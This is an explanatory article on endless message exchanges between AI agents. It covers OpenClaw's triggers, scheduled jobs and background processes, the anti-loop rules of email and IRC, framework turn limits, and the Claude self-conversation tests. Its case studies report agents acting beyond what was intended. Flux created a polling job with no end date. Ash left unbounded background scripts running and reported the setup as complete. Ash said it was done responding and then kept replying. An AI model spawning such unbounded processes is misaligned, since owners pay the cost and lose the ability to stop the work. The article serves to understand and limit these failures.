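# Endless message exchanges between AI agents: how they start, what they cost and how to limit them

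## How two agents come to keep answering each other

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, taking actions such as sending messages, running commands and editing files. Agents now share chat channels and mailboxes with other agents, so a message from one agent may have another agent as its only reader. When each agent's message triggers the other's next message and no limit ends the series, the exchange is called a relay loop. It can go on without any person having decided when it ends, and someone pays for every message.

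Two agents can keep answering each other just because both were told to reply to the other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 experiment in which a researcher gave this instruction to two agents, Ash and Flux, which then wrote to each other for about an hour. The researcher was a non-owner, meaning someone who can message an agent but has no authority over it. An agent's owner runs it and pays for it, so the researcher who started the exchange did not bear its cost.

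The instruction has a trigger and an action, but no limit on the number of replies, no deadline and no goal that would complete the work. The follow-up question makes the exchange even harder to end. Conversations between people eventually reach a remark that needs no answer, such as "thanks, that's clear", but when every message ends with a question, the other agent always has something to answer.

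### One cycle, step by step

Ash and Flux ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for always-on agents. It connects a language model of the owner's choice to chat channels, files, a command line and a scheduler. Its central program, the Gateway, runs continuously and calls the model only when there is a trigger, such as a new message. A turn is one such call and the reply or action it produces. A run is the series of turns that one trigger sets off, and it ends when the agent has nothing more to do for that trigger.

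Suppose Ash posts a message in a channel that Flux also reads. Flux's Gateway finds the stored conversation the message belongs to and checks whether a run is already under way there. According to the June 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Messages*, a message that arrives during a run joins that run by default; otherwise it starts a new one. The Gateway also stores message identifiers for a short time, so that a message the chat service delivers twice does not start two runs. This check does not stop a relay, because every reply is a new message with its own identifier.

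Next the Gateway puts together the context, which is all the text the model reads on a turn: its instructions, stored notes and the conversation so far. Model providers bill for this text, and for what the model writes, by the token, a unit somewhat shorter than a word. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model has access to the agent's history and abilities only through the context. The context therefore has to include the relay instruction on every turn, either as part of the conversation or from a file. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, the software inserts an agent's standing instructions from its workspace files into every session (each separate conversation). A relay instruction that an agent has copied into such a file therefore carries over to later conversations.

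The June version also encouraged the model to answer. When a channel supplied earlier messages, the software put them under a heading that marked them as context, and put the newest message under a heading that ended in "respond to this".

The model then produces either a text reply or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This begins another turn in the same run. A conversational reply may need only one turn. The Gateway posts the reply and saves the conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a confirmed final reply to the conversation the message came from ends the run.

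Flux has finished. But its reply has just arrived in the channel as a new message, and Ash's Gateway goes through the same steps.

Each agent's records show a message received, an answer sent and a run completed without error. Neither agent is stuck, but the exchange between them doesn't end. A time limit on single runs doesn't stop it, because every run is short. If each message draws a reply with probability *p*, whatever came before, the expected number of messages, counting the first, is 1/(1 − *p*). That gives 10 messages for *p* = 0.9 and 100 for *p* = 0.99. If the agents follow the word "whenever" exactly, *p* is 1 and the expected number is no longer finite. Real agents follow instructions less regularly, so a real relay may well stop by itself, but nobody can know in advance after how many messages.

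In current OpenClaw, the model can answer an incoming message with a fixed marker that means "no reply". The Gateway then closes the run and posts nothing. Using the marker once ends a relay, provided that nothing else starts a run, but the relay instruction doesn't allow the model to use it.

An agent may keep replying even after it announces that it will stop. In another of their case studies, Shapira and colleagues saw Ash write "I'm done responding" over a dozen times, then respond again each time someone new addressed it. Ash could not filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. If one of two relaying agents made such an announcement, the other would receive it as another message to answer.

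### Three engines of repetition

Scheduled jobs and background scripts, as well as messages, can keep agents busy. A scheduled job can start a run without a new message, and a background script can repeat without a run or a model call. An owner who wants to stop an exchange has to know which of the three is driving it, because each has to be turned off separately.

For messages, the switch is a setting that controls whether other bots can start runs. According to OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection*, an agent on Discord, Slack or Mattermost accepts messages from other bots by default, subject to the ordinary rules about who may write to it and whether a message must mention it. Setting `allowBots: false` stops bot messages from starting runs. Telegram has no such setting, and bots there go through the same sender checks as people, so the owner has to use those checks to exclude them. Only one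 of the two owners needs to act. If Flux's Gateway starts no more runs for bots, Ash's last message goes unanswered and Ash has nothing more to reply to.

That holds only if nothing but messages can start an agent's runs. A scheduled job, or cron job, is a task that the computer starts at set times without a new request. According to OpenClaw's *Automations*, the scheduler "wakes the agent at the right time". Such a job can be used to check for new messages and answer them, which is called polling. During the relay, Flux set up a polling job with no end date to check for messages from Ash. Bot messages can stay visible in a conversation even when they aren't allowed to start runs, so a polling job could continue an exchange after the owner had blocked them from doing so.

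Polling can also make an agent answer the same message repeatedly, because a schedule fires whether or not there is anything new, while a message normally triggers only one run. Shapira and colleagues gave an agent the harmless instruction to check email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to emails it had already answered. They first told it to devise its own way of tracking earlier replies, and finally restricted it to unread mail.

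The heartbeat is a regular wake-up for the agent as a whole. At the time of the relay, OpenClaw's Gateway started a turn every 30 minutes by default and prompted the model to work through a checklist file named HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed acknowledgement, which the software suppressed. At that interval, an agent makes 48 checks a day, even if nothing appears in the channel. In July 2026 the heartbeat was still a separate mechanism, and OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* listed an interval of `0m` as the way to disable it. The heartbeat has since become an ordinary scheduled job, as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes. A new installation gets one job named "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies a different starting interval. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* documents scheduled heartbeats for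 that company's own agent program.

Switching off a scheduled job takes more care than switching off a message trigger. The schedule is stored in the Gateway, not in the model, and OpenClaw's *How automations work* confirms that stored jobs survive a restart. Stopping a recurring job in mid-run cancels only that run, and the next one stays scheduled. Deleting a conversation does not remove the jobs linked to it, according to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*. The owner has to disable or remove the job itself by running `openclaw automations disable` or `openclaw automations remove` with the job's identifier. (Release 2026.8.1 renamed cron jobs "automations" but kept the old commands working.) The global setting `cron.enabled: false` turns off all of OpenClaw's scheduled jobs.

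Before the relay, the same researcher asked Ash to record the time of its last check in a file and watch for the file going stale. Ash started two shell scripts and left them running in the background, one to update the file and one to monitor it, then reported the setup as complete. Neither script had a stopping condition. Background scripts like these use processor time and disk space but no tokens, so they don't show up on the model provider's bill.

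In current OpenClaw, a command that the agent starts as an independent background service has no built-in timeout. OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool* warns that the Stop button leaves such a service running, and that stopping a scheduled job does not stop separate processes created while preparing it. The process tool's `kill` action ends the service, as does resetting or deleting the session. New output from a running background command does not start a model turn, but by default the command's exit does, so that the agent can pick up the result. If the agent then starts the command again, its next exit starts another turn.

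### Repetition that is not a relay loop

Several other problems look like a relay loop in a log but need different remedies. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a broad class, the infinite agentic loop, in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective stopping condition. One source it lists is retry and repair logic, in which a step fails and the program repeats it without success. In that case the agent has not finished its task, and the repetition can occur within a single run. Better error handling would stop the retries but not a relay, because every run in a relay succeeds.

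A model can also repeat the same words. Language models write one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far, and a phrase that has occurred several times can become more likely to occur again. Shapira and colleagues note that developers have fixed this in many cases for newer models, although reasoning models loop in new ways. This kind of repetition can happen within one reply, without a second agent. In a relay, the messages may all differ because each follow-up question moves the subject along, so a filter that looks for duplicate text could miss the whole exchange.

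Long exchanges that do useful work are the hardest to distinguish from pointless ones. In the same study, an agent named Doug, which had learned to download research papers, was asked to teach the skill to another agent, Mira. Doug's instructions at first failed on Mira's machine, whose setup was different. Over several rounds, the two agents compared what went wrong, adapted the method and got it working. From outside, this also looks like two bots answering each other repeatedly, but somebody wanted the result and both agents could check it. Producing something is not enough to set an exchange apart, since Ash and Flux also produced a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested. A message count cannot separate these cases, and any limit strict enough to cut off every relay early will sometimes cut off work like Doug and Mira's.

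### Limits and coverage

Agent software commonly uses four kinds of limit. A turn limit stops the agent or the exchange after a set number of turns. A rate limit caps the number of messages per unit of time, but not the total. A total budget caps the tokens, money or time used for a whole piece of work, however many agents share it. A human checkpoint pauses the exchange until a person approves continuing it.

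Whether any of these ends a relay depends on its coverage, meaning whether it applies to the path where the repetition happens. Hou and colleagues judge a limit by this test, since a program may contain a maximum that is correctly written and switched on but never stops the repetition because it sits outside the repeating path. For example, a limit of ten turns per run stops an agent that retries a failing command within one run. In a relay, however, each run may use only one turn, and the count restarts with the next message, so the two agents can exchange ten thousand messages without either agent's turn count reaching two.

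Time limits can fail in the same way. By default, OpenClaw stops a scheduled agent job after 60 minutes if it runs apart from the main conversation. This stops a run that hangs, but not a job that takes one minute and repeats every half hour, because nothing adds up the time across runs. A token budget for the whole exchange would count every run, whether a message or a schedule started it, but would still miss Ash's two shell scripts, which used no tokens.

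## Reply loops in email and chat before language models

By 1993, programs in chat channels could keep answering each other, and internet engineers added rules to their messaging standards to prevent this. Most of these standards are RFCs ("requests for comments"), the numbered documents in which the engineers publish their protocols. The rules use three methods: marking automatic messages so that other programs don't answer them, recording who has already received an answer, and attaching a counter that reduces the number of steps a message has left each time it is passed on.

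### Two holiday notices

Moore (2004) explains in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* that a loop can occur when the sender and the recipient of an email both have an autoresponder. Suppose Maria emails Tom and then leaves on holiday with her autoresponder on. Tom is also away, so his autoresponder replies that he is back on the 20th. This reply reaches Maria's mailbox as a new message, so her autoresponder answers that she is back on the 25th. Tom's autoresponder answers that, and so on. If each notice takes five seconds, the two programs send 17,280 notices in the first day.

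Neither notice contains a question, but a rule to answer every incoming message is enough to keep programs this simple in a loop, which is why Moore wrote that an autoresponder "MUST NOT blindly send a response for every message received". He also warned of "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one incoming message triggers several outgoing ones, each of which triggers several more. To make this less likely, he advised sending each automatic response to only one recipient.

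### Marking automatic messages

Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a text chat system that predates the web, has two commands for sending text to others, PRIVMSG and NOTICE. *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993) distinguishes them by forbidding automatic replies to a NOTICE, including error messages from servers. The rule was meant to prevent loops between "automatons", defined as "clients with either an AI or other interactive program controlling their actions". If Tom's autoresponder ran on IRC and sent its reply as a NOTICE, Maria's would not reply and the exchange would end after two messages.

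The open chat standard Matrix has a similar message type, `m.notice`, intended mainly for responses from automated programs. The August 2023 version of Matrix's *Client-Server API* prohibits automatic responses to these messages, to help prevent loops in which "two automated clients continuously exchange messages". Chat apps should also display them differently from ordinary messages.

For email, Moore put the mark in the message header, the technical information above the text. A field named `Auto-Submitted` has the value `auto-replied` if a program is answering another message, and `auto-generated` if a program sends the message on its own, for example from a cron job. A person's message has no such field, or the value `no`. Autoresponders should not answer a message with any other value. Under this rule, Tom's notice carries the mark, Maria's autoresponder does not answer it, and the exchange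 again ends after two messages.

Marking works only if the receiving program checks for the mark. If Maria's autoresponder neither adds marks nor checks for them, it answers Tom's marked notice with an unmarked one. Tom's autoresponder cannot distinguish that reply from a message Maria wrote herself, so the loop continues even though Tom's program follows the rule.

An empty return address can prevent a loop. Every email has a return address for failure reports, separate from the visible "From" line, and Moore recommended that autoresponders send their replies to it. If Tom's notice has an empty return address, Maria's autoresponder has nowhere to send a reply, even if it doesn't check marks. A badly written program that replies to the "From" address would still loop.

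Mail servers use the same method for their own failure notices. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for passing mail between servers, requires these notices to have an empty return address and prohibits servers from sending a failure notice about any message with an empty return address. Otherwise, an undeliverable failure notice could cause another failure notice.

Not all programmers followed the rules in Moore's document, RFC 3834. In a piece also titled *RFC 3834*, the engineer Bortzmeyer (2007) joked that an intern who hadn't read the document had written most autoresponders. He was complaining about the absence notices that people get from strangers after writing to a mailing list. Moore's rules covered these too, saying that an autoresponder should send an absence notice only if the message lists the absent person's own address among its recipients.

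### Keeping a record of who has had an answer

Sieve is a language for writing mail-filtering rules, and its vacation extension adds a holiday autoresponder. The autoresponder records each notice it sends and does not repeat it to the same address within a set period (Showalter and Freed, 2008, *Sieve Email Filtering*). The default period is normally seven days, which Moore also recommended for absence notices.

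Suppose Tom's autoresponder keeps such a record and Maria's follows no rules. Maria writes to Tom, his program sends its notice and stores her address, and her program answers the notice. Tom's program finds that it has already stored her address and sends nothing, so the exchange ends after three messages. If only Maria's program kept a record, the exchange would end after four. A record is more robust than a mark because it stops the loop even if only one side keeps it.

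The vacation rule is only a rate limit, but it ends this loop because each notice answers the one before. Once Tom's program skips a reply, Maria's has nothing to answer, and the loop doesn't restart when the seven days are over. A scheduled job that wrote to Tom every week could restart it.

The program also needs to decide whether two notices are the same. Showalter and Freed let users give a notice a name, called a handle, and the program treats all notices with the same handle as one, whatever their text. Without a handle, it compares the notices as the user wrote them, before filling in variable parts, so a notice whose subject line quotes the incoming subject still counts as the same notice each time. The program may limit how many responses it remembers, but the limit must be at least 1,000, and it should discard the oldest first.

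An administrator can weaken this protection by setting the minimum period to zero, according to *Pigeonhole Sieve*, the documentation for the Dovecot mail server's version of Sieve. Users can then send a notice for every incoming message that meets the other conditions. The documentation advises against this setting.

### Counting steps

A message can also circulate without anyone answering it. If Maria's mailbox forwards all mail to Tom's, and Tom's forwards all mail to Maria's, a single message can go back and forth between them. Each mail server that handles it adds a "Received" line to the message's header, so a server can count those lines and reject the message when there are too many. Klensin calls this method "effective, although rarely optimal" and recommends a high threshold, normally at least 100 lines. Servers may use other methods, but they must be able to detect and stop trivial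 loops.

Microsoft's *Setting the Message Hop Count* describes the same check in Windows Server 2003. The administrator sets a maximum number of hops, or steps from one server to the next. If a message exceeds that maximum, the server returns it to the sender with a failure report.

Internet packets, the small blocks into which computers divide the data they send, have a counter that runs down instead. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) gave each packet an 8-bit "time to live" field, which can hold a number up to 255. The sender sets the number, and every machine that processes the packet on its way lowers it by at least one. If the number reaches zero before the packet arrives, the network destroys the packet. The unit is officially a second, but each machine must subtract at least one even if it takes less time, so the field also limits the number of steps. This prevents a packet from circulating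 forever if faulty routing sends it in a circle.

Neither counter would stop the holiday notices, because both limit how far one message travels and the autoresponders keep creating new ones. Each notice starts with no "Received" lines and normally passes through only a few servers before reaching the other mailbox, so it stays far below the threshold of 100. Its packets also start with a fresh time to live. A turn limit that restarts on every run has the same weakness.

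Email contains some of the information needed to count replies. Showalter and Freed require a holiday notice to give the identifier of the message it answers, if it has one, in a field called `In-Reply-To`. They also recommend adding the identifier to `References`, a field that can list earlier messages in the conversation. Software could count the entries in `References` and stop replying after, say, twenty. Neither Showalter and Freed nor Moore proposed this.

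### Applying the rules to language-model agents

Moore's definition of a "personal responder" includes a program that analyzes a message sent to one person's address and chooses its response accordingly. An AI agent that answers its owner's email fits this definition, so under his recommendations it should mark its replies and not answer marked messages. Moore did not consider instant messaging, so the recommendations don't cover agents in chat channels.

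A ban on answering automatic messages would have stopped Ash and Flux, the two relaying agents, after the first message. It would also have stopped Doug and Mira, the agents that worked out together how to download research papers. OpenClaw's `allowBots: false` setting has the same drawback, because it excludes useful bots along with pointless ones. A holiday notice rarely needs an answer, but people often set up agents to work with other agents.

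The email rules allowed for programs that need to talk to each other. Moore listed services that accept messages from other programs and permitted an automatic response to have its replies sent to another autoresponder. He required anyone who set this up to prevent loops but did not prescribe a method. Ash and Flux were in this situation, since each kept asking the other for a reply.

Keeping a record works less well if the software compares the texts of messages. A holiday autoresponder sends a fixed notice, but a language model writes a new reply each time, without a template that the software could match.

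A record of senders would still work, whatever the agents write. A limit of one reply per sender per week would end a relay within a few messages, but it would also have stopped Doug and Mira before they finished their several rounds of corrections. An allowance of twenty replies, which is in effect a turn limit for each pair of agents, might have let them finish, but a pointless relay could also use all twenty.

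A counter would work only if each reply continued the count from the message it answers. Suppose the first message carries the number 10, each reply carries one less than the message before it, and the software doesn't answer a message that carries 0. Two agents can then exchange at most 11 messages. The software on both sides has to do the counting, since a model could omit or change the number. A scheduled job that writes a new message has no earlier number to continue from, so it would start again at 10.

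In a group, even a working counter can allow a very large number of messages. If five agents share a channel and each replies separately to every message from the others, each message draws four replies. A counter that starts at 10 then allows 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,101 messages. This is sorcerer's apprentice mode. The counter limits the length of each chain of replies, but the number of chains keeps growing, so limiting the total requires a cap that applies to all the chains together.

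### Agent-messaging standards and drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, is now discussing standards for how agents communicate. In January, Raggett (2026) described a proposed IETF working group that expected to build on existing protocols such as Agent2Agent, an open protocol that lets agents work together on tasks.

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol makes it difficult for one agent to tell whether another is going to stop. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a principle of "opaque execution", which lets agents work together without revealing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. A limit on an exchange would therefore have to be part of the messages or of the software that carries them. The specification also calls for support for "(potentially very) long-running tasks", so a low fixed limit could interrupt work the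 protocol is meant to allow.

Automatic messages are also hard to recognize on the web. According to Hood (2026), in *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)*, agent traffic passes through HTTP, the web's transfer protocol, "indistinguishably from human-initiated requests". A program that can't tell that a request comes from an agent can't apply a rule like IRC's. HTTP also lacks the means of identification that large agent systems need, and the draft proposes a separate protocol for agents. It is an independent submission, not an agreed standard.

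Other drafts are mainly about connecting agents securely. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) derives requirements for future IETF protocols. Its summary lists multimodal communication, session management, discovery, security, identity and authentication, but does not mention loops. *AIPF* (2026) notes that Agent2Agent has no defined "delegation chain model", a standard way to handle permission when one agent passes work to a second, which passes it on again. A record of such a chain could also carry a counter from one agent to the next.

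One small vendor, AgentNet, advertises a counter of this kind. According to its *A2A Protocol*, which describes the company's own software and not the Agent2Agent standard, an agent can hire another agent for part of a task, and that agent can hire a third, up to five hops deep. Each new call keeps the chain's identifier and receives a smaller budget, so the limits do not reset. The limits apply to calls made through AgentNet's software, so if two agents also share an ordinary chat channel, their messages there would bypass the hop limit.

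## Conversing language-model agents and their turn limits, 2023 to 2025

Reply loops came back in 2023, when researchers began to connect language models to each other and let them talk. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) built pairs of agents that solved tasks by exchanging messages, and some pairs ended up thanking each other or saying goodbye indefinitely. Agent software can stop such a conversation when the model signals that the work is done, or when the number of turns or messages reaches a maximum. Both methods work when one program runs the whole conversation. But in a chat channel, where each agent's software handles one message at a time, a common form of the count never reaches its maximum.

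### Endless thanks in CAMEL

A CAMEL session starts with a person's idea, such as a trading bot for the stock market, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. A model turns the idea into a specific task. One agent, the "AI user", then plays the trader and gives instructions one at a time. The other, the "AI assistant", plays the programmer and answers each with a solution. Both agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model much weaker than those of 2026, and no person took part after the opening prompts.

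The CAMEL prompts kept the conversation going by requiring the assistant agent to end every solution with "Next request" and the user agent to keep giving instructions until it judged the task complete. The follow-up question in the instruction to Ash and Flux, the two agents in the 2026 relay, had much the same effect, but only the CAMEL agents had a task they could finish.

Li and colleagues report four recurring problems. The assistant sometimes began giving instructions itself, merely repeated the ones it received, or promised to do something ("I will...") and never did it. The agents also sometimes exchanged thanks or goodbyes endlessly. Li and colleagues write that in some cases the agents were aware of the loop but "unable to break out of it".

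An agent can't end such a conversation by saying goodbye, because the software passes every message to the other model, which has to reply and says goodbye in turn. Before 2025, security researchers had shown that hostile text could make agents loop, but the loops in CAMEL arose without an attacker.

To give the agents a way out, Li and colleagues told the AI user to reply with a fixed end-of-task marker, and nothing else, once the task was complete. The conversation ended when this marker appeared. It also ended if:

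- the AI user gave no instruction for three rounds;
- the assistant gave the user an instruction, which meant that the roles had flipped;
- either agent reached the model's token limit; or
- the conversation reached 40 messages.

The three-round rule suits the loop of thanks best. Neither "thank you" nor "goodbye" is an instruction, so the loop would end after three rounds, long before the 40-message cap. The rule would not stop an AI user that kept inventing instructions after the task was done, but the cap would.

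Li and colleagues set the cap because the cost "grows quadratically with the length of the conversation". The model rereads the earlier messages on every turn, so a conversation twice as long costs about four times as much. The cap also limited the project's total size. One of their datasets has 25,000 conversations (50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and 10 tasks for each pair), or at most a million messages at 40 per conversation.

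Many of these conversations were useful. On 100 tasks, human judges compared the two agents' solutions with single answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, and preferred the agents' solution in 76.3% of 453 votes and the single answer in 10.4%. The comparison favors the agents somewhat, because GPT-4, a stronger model, had first condensed their conversation into a final solution. Even so, banning conversations between agents would probably have made answers worse.

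### The model's signal and the software's count

Agent frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build agents, adopted both kinds of rule. A stop signal from the model depends on the state of the work, but the model may give it too early or never. A turn limit will always end the exchange if it covers the path the messages take, but it may end it when the work is half finished.

Microsoft's AutoGen framework lets several agents talk as a team. In one Microsoft example, one agent writes a text and a second criticizes it. A developer can set such a conversation to stop when a message contains a chosen phrase, such as "TERMINATE" (`TextMentionTermination`), or after a maximum number of messages (`MaxMessageTermination`). `TextMentionTermination` only checks whether the phrase appears, so a writer agent that asked "Is this good enough to TERMINATE?" could end the conversation before the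 critic answered. `MaxMessageTermination` counts the original task as a message, so a maximum of 10 leaves nine messages for the agents.

`MaxMessageTermination` counts messages from the whole team, so it would stop an endless exchange between two agents in that team. It is less effective against repetition within a single response. According to Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*, the count excludes agent events by default, including the results of tool calls. The team also checks its conditions only after an agent has responded. Repeated calls to a failing tool within one response would therefore not count toward the maximum.

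AutoGen no longer receives new features, and Microsoft's *AutoGen* directs new users to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. AG2, which grew out of AutoGen, lets developers either set limits when they start a chat or configure an agent to end it under certain conditions, according to AG2's *Terminating Conversations Between Agents*.

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, represents a program as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call or a tool call, and the connections determine which step comes next. The `recursion_limit` setting limits the number of steps. A program that reaches the limit stops with an error, which according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* "prevents infinite loops". LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* demonstrates this with a program that always reaches the limit. One node outputs "keep going!", a second node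 acts, and the first node runs again.

Stopping an agent with an error can waste the work it has done. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a question on LangChain's forum, nirgi reports that the program that started the agent doesn't get the partial response back. LangChain's guide suggests tracking the remaining steps and returning the results before the steps run out.

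Developers can also find the limit too low. The tutorial site Machine Learning Plus gives the default as 25 steps, although current versions may use another number. LangChain advises developers who reach the limit unexpectedly to look for an accidental loop. It also says complex programs may reach the default in normal use, and its example for them raises the limit to 1,000. If such a program also contains an accidental loop, the loop can run for up to 1,000 steps before the limit stops it.

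In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a run alternates between model calls and tool calls, as in OpenClaw. The run ends when the model produces a final answer without requesting a tool, so the model needs no special phrase to show that it has finished. The setting `max_turns` limits the number of turns. OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as one model call, including any resulting tool calls. The default is 10 in Tessl's copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0.

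An agent that exceeds this limit stops with the error `MaxTurnsExceeded`. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the developer can have the software return a prepared answer instead, such as a message that the agent couldn't finish within the limit. They can also keep this answer out of the conversation history so that the model doesn't read it on the next run.

The limit also covers handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another within the same run. If two agents kept handing a conversation back and forth, together they would use up the 10 turns.

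CrewAI, another framework for teams of agents, limits each agent's iterations with a setting called `max_iter`. In the forum thread *Agent stops in the middle and never goes to the end*, a user wanted to collect data from 100 to 300 web addresses, but the agent was stopping partway through the list. Someone replied that the default limit was 20 iterations and suggested setting `max_iter` explicitly. If each address took one iteration, the default would stop the agent after 20 addresses.

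These numbers are hard to compare because the frameworks count different things. Suppose an agent calls the model, uses a tool, calls the model, uses another tool and calls the model a last time to write its answer. That is three turns in OpenAI's framework, but five steps in a simple LangGraph program with one node for the model and one for the tools. AutoGen's default message count may rise by only one, for the final answer. A developer who moves an agent to another framework and keeps the same number therefore changes the limit. Hou and colleagues found that some agent code has no effective limit.

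### Repeated steps and missed endings

Agents often repeat themselves or fail to notice that they have finished, even when they are given a specific task. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, each trace recording the messages and actions in one attempt at a task.

Six human experts took part in the labeling. The researchers developed a list of 14 types of failure from the traces, revising the definitions where the experts disagreed. The experts' agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A language model then applied the categories to the larger collection.

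Repeated steps made up 15.7% of all labeled failures, the largest share of any type. Failure to recognize that the task was complete made up 12.4%, about twice the 6.2% for stopping too early. One trace can contain several failures, so the share of attempts in which agents repeated steps may differ from 15.7%.

Repetition can be harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories to agents that carry out investigations. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem. Stopping these agents at the first repeated step would have interrupted most of the successful attempts.

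The figures are little help in estimating how often relays occur, because the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied had a shared workspace and an orchestrator, a program that directs all the agents. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), step repetition requires a shared process of this kind and does not arise when each agent has its own context. That seems too strong, because the agent that Shapira and colleagues told to check its email had its own context and still answered the same messages repeatedly.

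A relay is a different failure from these 14 types, though. The closest type is the failure to recognize completion, but Ash and Flux had no task that they could have recognized as complete.

### Free conversation between two copies of a model

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behavior published in May 2025, describes tests in which two copies of the model talked to each other without a task, given prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Anthropic analyzed the wording of 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

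In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most had moved to spiritual themes, often with emoji or empty space instead of words. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and one conversation contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls that basically all the conversations followed this course.

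The copies of Claude Opus 4 thanked each other much as the CAMEL agents had, although Opus 4 was a much stronger model. Writing about silence didn't stop the conversation either. In one of Anthropic's examples, a copy wrote "[Silence]" and the other answered "[Perfect stillness]". The software called the model to produce each of these and treated both as ordinary messages.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically came to a natural conclusion before the spiritual phase. Their prompts left them free to stop, whereas Ash and Flux had an instruction to keep replying, so an option to end the exchange might have made less difference to Ash and Flux.

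Anthropic also ran automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role. In about 13% of them, the model entered the same spiritual state within 50 turns, so giving two agents a job doesn't guarantee that they will still be working on it many messages later.

The topic that conversations drift toward depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on later tests by Anthropic, lists the most common topic for several models in the same 30-turn setup. It was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 50%) and "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46%). A filter that recognized pointless exchanges by their spiritual language would therefore work for only some models.

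The experiment ended all these conversations at turn 30, regardless of what the copies were writing, so it doesn't show how long the copies would have continued on their own.

### Why a per-run limit misses a relay

In a chat, each incoming message starts a new run, so the count towards a limit such as `max_turns` restarts. OpenAI's developer guide, also titled *Running agents*, states that "One SDK run is one application-level turn", where "turn" means a whole answer to a user, which may take several model calls.

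The SDK's sessions carry the conversation over from one answer to the next, so the model can read everything the two agents have written. The turn limit, however, applies only to the current answer.

Suppose two agents exchange 400 messages in a channel, and each has a limit of 10 turns per run. Every message comes from a separate run. A run takes one turn if the model just writes a reply, and two if it first uses a tool, such as one that reads a file. The exchange then takes between 400 and 800 turns, but no run takes more than two, so the limit never stops the exchange. Even if every run used all 10 turns, the agents could take 4,000 turns to write the 400 messages and then continue.

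A lower turn limit would not stop the relay. With a maximum of two turns, the same 400 messages would go through. With a maximum of one, the agents could continue the relay in plain text, but neither could use a tool and then report the result, so the owner would lose most of the agent's useful work.

What matters is where the software keeps the count. If every reply takes one turn, a limit of 10 has these effects:

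| What the software counts | Count after 400 messages | Effect of a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in each run | 1 in each of 400 runs | The relay continues |
| One agent's turns across all its runs | 200 | The relay ends after about 20 messages |
| Messages in the whole exchange | 400 | The relay ends after 10 messages |

An AutoGen team can count every turn in an exchange because one program runs all its agents. Ash and Flux each had a separate Gateway, so neither agent's run included the other's turns. One owner could still have ended the relay alone by counting their own agent's replies across runs and stopping it at a limit.

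A model's own stop signal has the same problem. A phrase such as "TERMINATE" works in AutoGen because the software running the team of agents checks for it and stops calling them. In a chat channel, the phrase is more text to answer unless the software on at least one side also checks for it.

A small change would turn one of OpenAI's example chat programs into a relay. The program runs an endless loop in which it waits for a person to type something, starts a run and prints the answer. This is harmless because nothing happens until the person types. If a developer replaced the typed text with another agent's latest reply, the program would no longer wait for anyone, and the count toward `max_turns` would restart on every pass.

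## The relay experiment of February 2026 and the correction of its length

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues deliberately set up a relay between Ash and Flux, two agents whose separate Gateways kept no shared count of turns. The exchange lasted about an hour on February 8 and ended when the agents stopped their own scheduled jobs. The first version of the team's report gave the length as at least nine days. The team later corrected this, but the old figure still circulates.

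### The agents and the people around them

The study lasted two weeks and involved six OpenClaw agents. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a cloud server, and had an email account and access to Discord. Ash and Flux belonged to Chris Wendler, one of the authors, and used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira had a different owner and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

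Twenty AI researchers took part, and the team encouraged them to try to break the agents. The researchers could write to Ash and Flux on Discord, but only Wendler had authority over these two agents.

The agents had more freedom than OpenClaw gives them by default. They could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and edit any file in their workspaces, including their own instructions. A more restricted agent might not have been able to start background scripts as Ash did.

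Shapira and colleagues state that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. According to these recommendations, an agent is not meant for use by several people, and owners should not give untrusted people direct access to channels such as Discord. The researchers call their setup a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system".

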